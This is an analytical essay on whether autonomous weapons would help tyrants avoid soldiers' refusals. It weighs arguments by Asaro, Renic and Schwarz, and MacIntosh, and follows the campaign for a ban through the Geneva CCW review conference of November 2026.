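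Heller's point about anger weakens Asaro's case in one respect, because police and soldiers also commit abuses that nobody ordered. People who live under a fairly mild autocrat with brutal police might be better off with machines that did only what the autocrat wanted.

Against the general case for unemotional weapons, Neil Renic and Schwarz (2023) point out in *Crimes of Dispassion* that much of the worst killing in history was unemotional too. In the Second Boer War, the British under Herbert Kitchener ran their drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders counted bodies, which gave their troops a reason to treat almost any villager as an enemy.

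To explain such killing, Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who argued that people's inhibitions weaken when an authority approves the violence, when routine divides it into small tasks that leave nobody with a decision to make, and when they stop regarding the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to intensify all three. The software sorts people into categories, and an operator who may have only seconds to object tends to trust it. They do not equate this with genocide. They concede that people are not a foolproof safeguard, but argue that people at least have a capacity for restraint that machines lack.

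This history only partly supports Asaro's argument. It supports his first step, because the killing required large organisations. But it is a reason not to rely on the second, because refusals within those organisations were too few to stop the killing. Kelman's account helps explain why more people didn't refuse, and also why a ruler might still want autonomous weapons. Getting thousands of people to the point where they will not refuse takes time and propaganda, and it may fail when the ruler most needs their obedience.

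The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2014), in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation...*, is much more hopeful about obedient machines. He argues that the rule of law is meant to apply the same principles to everyone, but that the people who enforce it are biased, tired and weak-willed, whereas robots could be "unbiased engines of legal purpose". He imagines a foreign power that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use any weapons it gave them to take revenge on the other side. The foreign power might do better to send machines it had programmed itself.

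MacIntosh also argues that autonomous weapons could threaten tyrants more than democracies. A drone that homed in on a ruler's mobile phone could end a dictatorship with one death, whereas a democracy has rules for replacing its leaders. He would let civilians have autonomous weapons so that they could bring down their dictators. But the dictator would probably have more drones and better defences than anyone else. An opposition movement may depend on a few well-known people with no guards, so the same drone could do it at least as much harm.

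Later evidence counts against MacIntosh's reassurance that only a broadly just society could produce the most advanced weapons. Beraja and colleagues found that an autocratic government's demand for control stimulated advanced AI development, and in 2020 Asaro named China and Russia among the countries close behind the United States in autonomous weapons. MacIntosh writes that he "would take it all back" if he did not expect people to use the weapons mostly within a just system, one that also offers discontented people work, education and redress. He and Asaro therefore disagree more about whether tyrants will have many of these weapons than about what an obedient machine would do for a tyrant.

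### Weapons that refuse, and who controls them

The third step assumes that machines obey, which was natural to assume in 2020. But language models now routinely decline requests that their developers have trained them to decline. Heller reports that several roboticists think they could prevent operators and commanders from overriding software like Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which blocks unlawful attacks. In Arkin's design, changing the permanent rules would require special permission with two keys.

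An autonomous weapon that follows only the law and is controlled by two keyholders might well kill fewer civilians than soldiers do in a war between states. It offers less protection against a tyrant, who can appoint both keyholders, change the law, and declare demonstrators terrorists before sending in the weapons. A soldier can refuse an order that is lawful but monstrous, whereas the weapon would carry it out.

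The design would restrain a ruler only if somebody else held a key. A country that exported the weapons could keep a key, though this would give it a veto over how another state used its own forces. In a democracy, a court or the legislature could hold a key. The reader who commented on Roff's post saw promise in cryptographic methods for controlling who may command automated forces, but thought it would be very hard to oversee the programming of powerful AI systems.

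Democracies have reason to solve that problem even if they never intend to use the weapons at home. Officers planning a coup today must recruit troops, any of whom might refuse or report them. With an automated force, a president, a general or a programmer who had secretly altered the command system might need almost no one's help. For democracies, the fourth step is most convincing in this case, because the plotters would not need to win over the police, the army or the public first.

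Automation might also weaken democratic control more gradually. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that democracies will go to war more readily when fewer of their soldiers die, although he adds that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect. Barack Obama made a similar point about remotely piloted drones in a 2020 interview that Renic and Schwarz quote, saying that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". Obama said he had to impose reforms from within, but he was also the president ordering the strikes, and a successor could have lifted those restraints.

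## What the argument means for a ban

A treaty is harder to undo than one president's reforms. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, has called for one since its launch in April 2013. But a treaty would address Asaro's worst cases only if it covered what governments do to their own people, and the talks in Geneva have mostly been about war.

### From academics to a campaign

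Academics raised the issue before the large human-rights organisations did. In 2009 Asaro's committee on robot arms control had few means of reaching governments. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human-rights clinic published a report on the subject in November 2012, and five months later Human Rights Watch helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Such organisations brought staff, money and experience of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. By 2025 the campaign had 270 member groups.

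The CCW's members agreed to hold talks seven months after the campaign's launch. The campaign can't take all the credit, because the Heyns report, which dates from two weeks before the launch, also helped bring the talks about. Asaro wrote some of the academic case for a ban and then, as a spokesperson, presented it to diplomats and journalists.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with the Harvard clinic, quotes Asaro's warning that the mere threat of automated violence could "serve to keep tyrants in power". It uses the quotation to argue that people might stay away from protests even if the machines never fired. This argument is close to the 2019 article's concern with political organising.

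Other themes of the article only resemble parts of the campaign's case. The campaign lists race, gender and "digital dehumanisation" among its main issues. Human Rights Watch uses "digital dehumanisation" to describe machines applying force to people because they match a profile made of proxies such as weight, heat or sound. Asaro similarly criticises police software that sorts people into threats and non-threats, but this doesn't show that the campaign took the idea from him.

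On race, Human Rights Watch cites a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They were wrong about light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but about darker-skinned women more than 20% of the time in one program and more than 34% in the other two. On gender, Human Rights Watch warns that software trained on military records might learn to treat young men as combatants. Better data could reduce both problems, but not the one raised by the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, who expects the main users of autonomous weapons to be states that already use lethal force disproportionately against people of colour. His argument is closer to Asaro's concern with who commands the machine.

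### The gap between war and policing

The CCW's members extended its first article to civil wars in 2001, but the amendment expressly excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". A protocol with that scope would restrict an army that used autonomous weapons against rebels holding a province, but not police who used the same weapons against a march. The members could write a wider protocol, because the amended article lets later protocols set their own scope. However, the expert group's discussions have concentrated on humanitarian law and human control, as Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains.

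The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows how a treaty can set different rules for war and policing. Its members promise never to develop, produce or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, and not to use tear gas as a method of warfare. But the convention allows the use of chemicals for law enforcement, "including domestic riot control purposes", so police may still use tear gas on citizens.

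There are sensible reasons to ban tear gas in war but allow police to use it. Troops who see a cloud of unknown gas may assume it is nerve gas and use nerve gas in return. In Vietnam, American forces also used tear gas to drive fighters out of bunkers and into the open, where they could be shot. But police without tear gas may resort to guns.

If states copied this arrangement for autonomous weapons, a government could lawfully build them for crowd control as long as it never used them in war. The treaty would then protect enemy soldiers from these weapons but not the government's own citizens.

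The comparison has limits, because the riot-control exception covers only agents whose effects soon pass, so nobody could use it to justify nerve gas. The equivalent for autonomous weapons would be a robot that sprays tear gas, not one that shoots to kill. Such a robot could still break up every march, though. Exceptions for the police are also hard to keep narrow. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-based gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention's members did not decide until 2021, in a vote that Russia opposed, that law enforcement does not include spraying such chemicals into the air.

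An exception for the police can also weaken the rule for war. In 2024 the convention's inspectors confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained riot-control gas. Autonomous weapons could move between policing and war even more easily, since the same drone could do either with a change of software.

### Human Rights Watch's case for covering the police

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty without this gap. It starts from the premise that human-rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war, and is stricter than the law of war about when the state may kill. Police may use force only when it is necessary and in proportion to the threat, and may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine would fail all three tests because it could misread a frightened person's behaviour, could not judge how much force was enough, and could not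 talk someone into putting down a weapon.

Crowds make these judgements harder, because peaceful and violent people mix, and a protester may carry a gas mask or a mock weapon to make a point. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. Its interpretations are authoritative but not legally binding.

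The proposed treaty has three main parts: a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, a ban on systems that lack such control or that target people, and rules for all other autonomous weapons. The phrase "use of force" is deliberate because it covers police operations as well as attacks in war.

Some of the case for a ban depends on what machines cannot do, and that part weakens as they improve. Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a machine that could calm a stand-off, but language models can now hold long and tactful conversations. Human Rights Watch also argues that killing by machine would violate human dignity even if the technology worked. Asaro's political argument gives a different reason to extend a ban to the police. A machine that could reliably pass all three tests might still obey a ruler who ordered it to ignore them.

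Other proposals deal with domestic use less directly. Volker Türk, the UN human-rights chief, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out an armed police robot if the ban applied outside war. Stop Killer Robots complained in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) that the CCW expert group's draft text did not address weapons aimed at people. The United States and several other countries had given the group an alternative set of draft articles explicitly based on humanitarian law.

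Even a treaty that covered the police would let them keep their surveillance systems, which appear to have reduced unrest in China without autonomous weapons. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that a treaty should contain strong safeguards for personal data because the weapons rely on it to choose their targets. Those safeguards would limit a ruler's ability to find opponents only if they also applied to surveillance systems without weapons.

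### Would a ban work?

The rulers Asaro fears most are the least likely to sign a treaty, or to keep to it if they do. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, much of its arsenal. But the convention's investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force used sarin and chlorine after the country joined.

Domestic repression is harder to deter than a forbidden attack on another state, because protesters have no drones with which to retaliate. A government that gasses enemy troops, by contrast, has to expect gas in return.

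Campaigners reply that a ban also affects the ruler's suppliers. It can make a weapon shameful to produce, so that banks and engineers avoid it, and it can oblige member states not to export it. In 2012 Asaro cited the landmine and cluster-munition treaties as examples. The reply is persuasive when a ruler has to import the machines, as many would, but weak when the ruler can make them or buy them from a large producer outside the treaty.

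A ban could do more in democracies, where it does not depend on a tyrant agreeing to it. A country that joined while its courts still worked could write the ban into its criminal law, so an officer who secretly built an automated force would be committing a crime long before any coup. But a later government could withdraw. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Withdrawal does at least take time and give the public some warning.

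Others object that the technology is too easy to copy. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses, which the Chemical Weapons Convention handles through declarations, inspections and trade controls. Software is harder to police, since a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in a program that the owner can install overnight. A ban would probably do little to stop a militia from getting a dozen autonomous drones. But Asaro is mainly worried about violence on a larger scale, such as holding down a capital city. That would take thousands of drones, with spare parts and maintenance crews, and a fleet of that size is harder to hide.

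In 2013, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who called a ban unworkable, proposed that the United States instead apply the existing law of war through its own weapons reviews, publish its standards and encourage other countries to adopt them. American governments have taken a similar position. A United States working paper from 2019, the year of Asaro's article, called existing humanitarian law "a comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons.

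The American paper of 4 November 2026 went further, according to Edwards's Newsweek report, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). It proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued that states could adopt and update such rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for members and non-members. It added that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that appropriate use of autonomy could reduce the risk to civilians. That last claim may be true of some weapons. But the proposal to spend five more years on expert work weakens the argument that non-binding rules would be faster.

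The law of war does not protect demonstrators, because it does not govern ordinary policing. Opponents of a treaty could argue that it would be redundant if autonomous police weapons already violate the right to life under human-rights law, as Human Rights Watch believes. But a treaty could also ban developing and producing these weapons, so a ruler who decided to ignore the law would first have to build a fleet of them.

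### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates legal rules on these weapons.

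Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument before the conference, and said that more than 70 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. About a dozen opposed a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Halfway through the conference, the campaign reported a count of 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The lower figure probably covers only states that took a position in Geneva, so support had not necessarily fallen.

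Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates therefore worked informally all week.

Løvold describes how they weakened the text. By Thursday evening, they had put brackets around all its operative parts to mark them as disputed. Friday's version proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify humanitarian law. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", although the promise of a treaty was gone. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and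 restrictions, and both were gone by half past three.

The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028. They did not settle whether it will be legally binding or what it will contain, and any of the CCW's 128 members can block it. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The new wording does go further than the previous mandate, which was only to formulate "elements of an instrument". Even so, the United States got much of what it wanted, with two years of further talks instead of five and no commitment to a treaty.

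### Routes around the veto

Supporters of a treaty disagree about how long to wait. Rauf expects them to look for another forum if the next two years produce nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urges them to move to one now.

One route to a ban is through Article 8 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of members (65) agrees, the UN must call a negotiating conference open to all states. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 members that were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text. That is only one more than needed, and they might not all support forcing a conference. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the CCW itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents who could not prevent the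 conference might therefore still claim a veto over its result.

Willing states could instead negotiate a separate treaty, as they did on landmines in the Ottawa process (1997) and on cluster munitions in the Oslo process (2008). Or they could go through the UN General Assembly, where states vote. Human Rights Watch (2025) prefers the Assembly to the CCW because it includes every UN member and can consider human rights and security as well as the law of war. At least two dozen countries outside the CCW attended an Assembly meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025. Either route would make it easier to cover police use of these weapons, but the United States and Russia would probably stay out of the treaty, as they have with the landmine treaty.

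States could also start by ruling out only domestic use. In 2024 the UN special rapporteur Morris Tidball-Binz asked governments for a voluntary pledge not to use autonomous weapons at home, alongside a treaty against those that target people. A government that made the pledge could still use the weapons against a foreign enemy, so it would not need to wait for its rivals to pledge too. But the army would keep the weapons, and a later ruler could use them at home.
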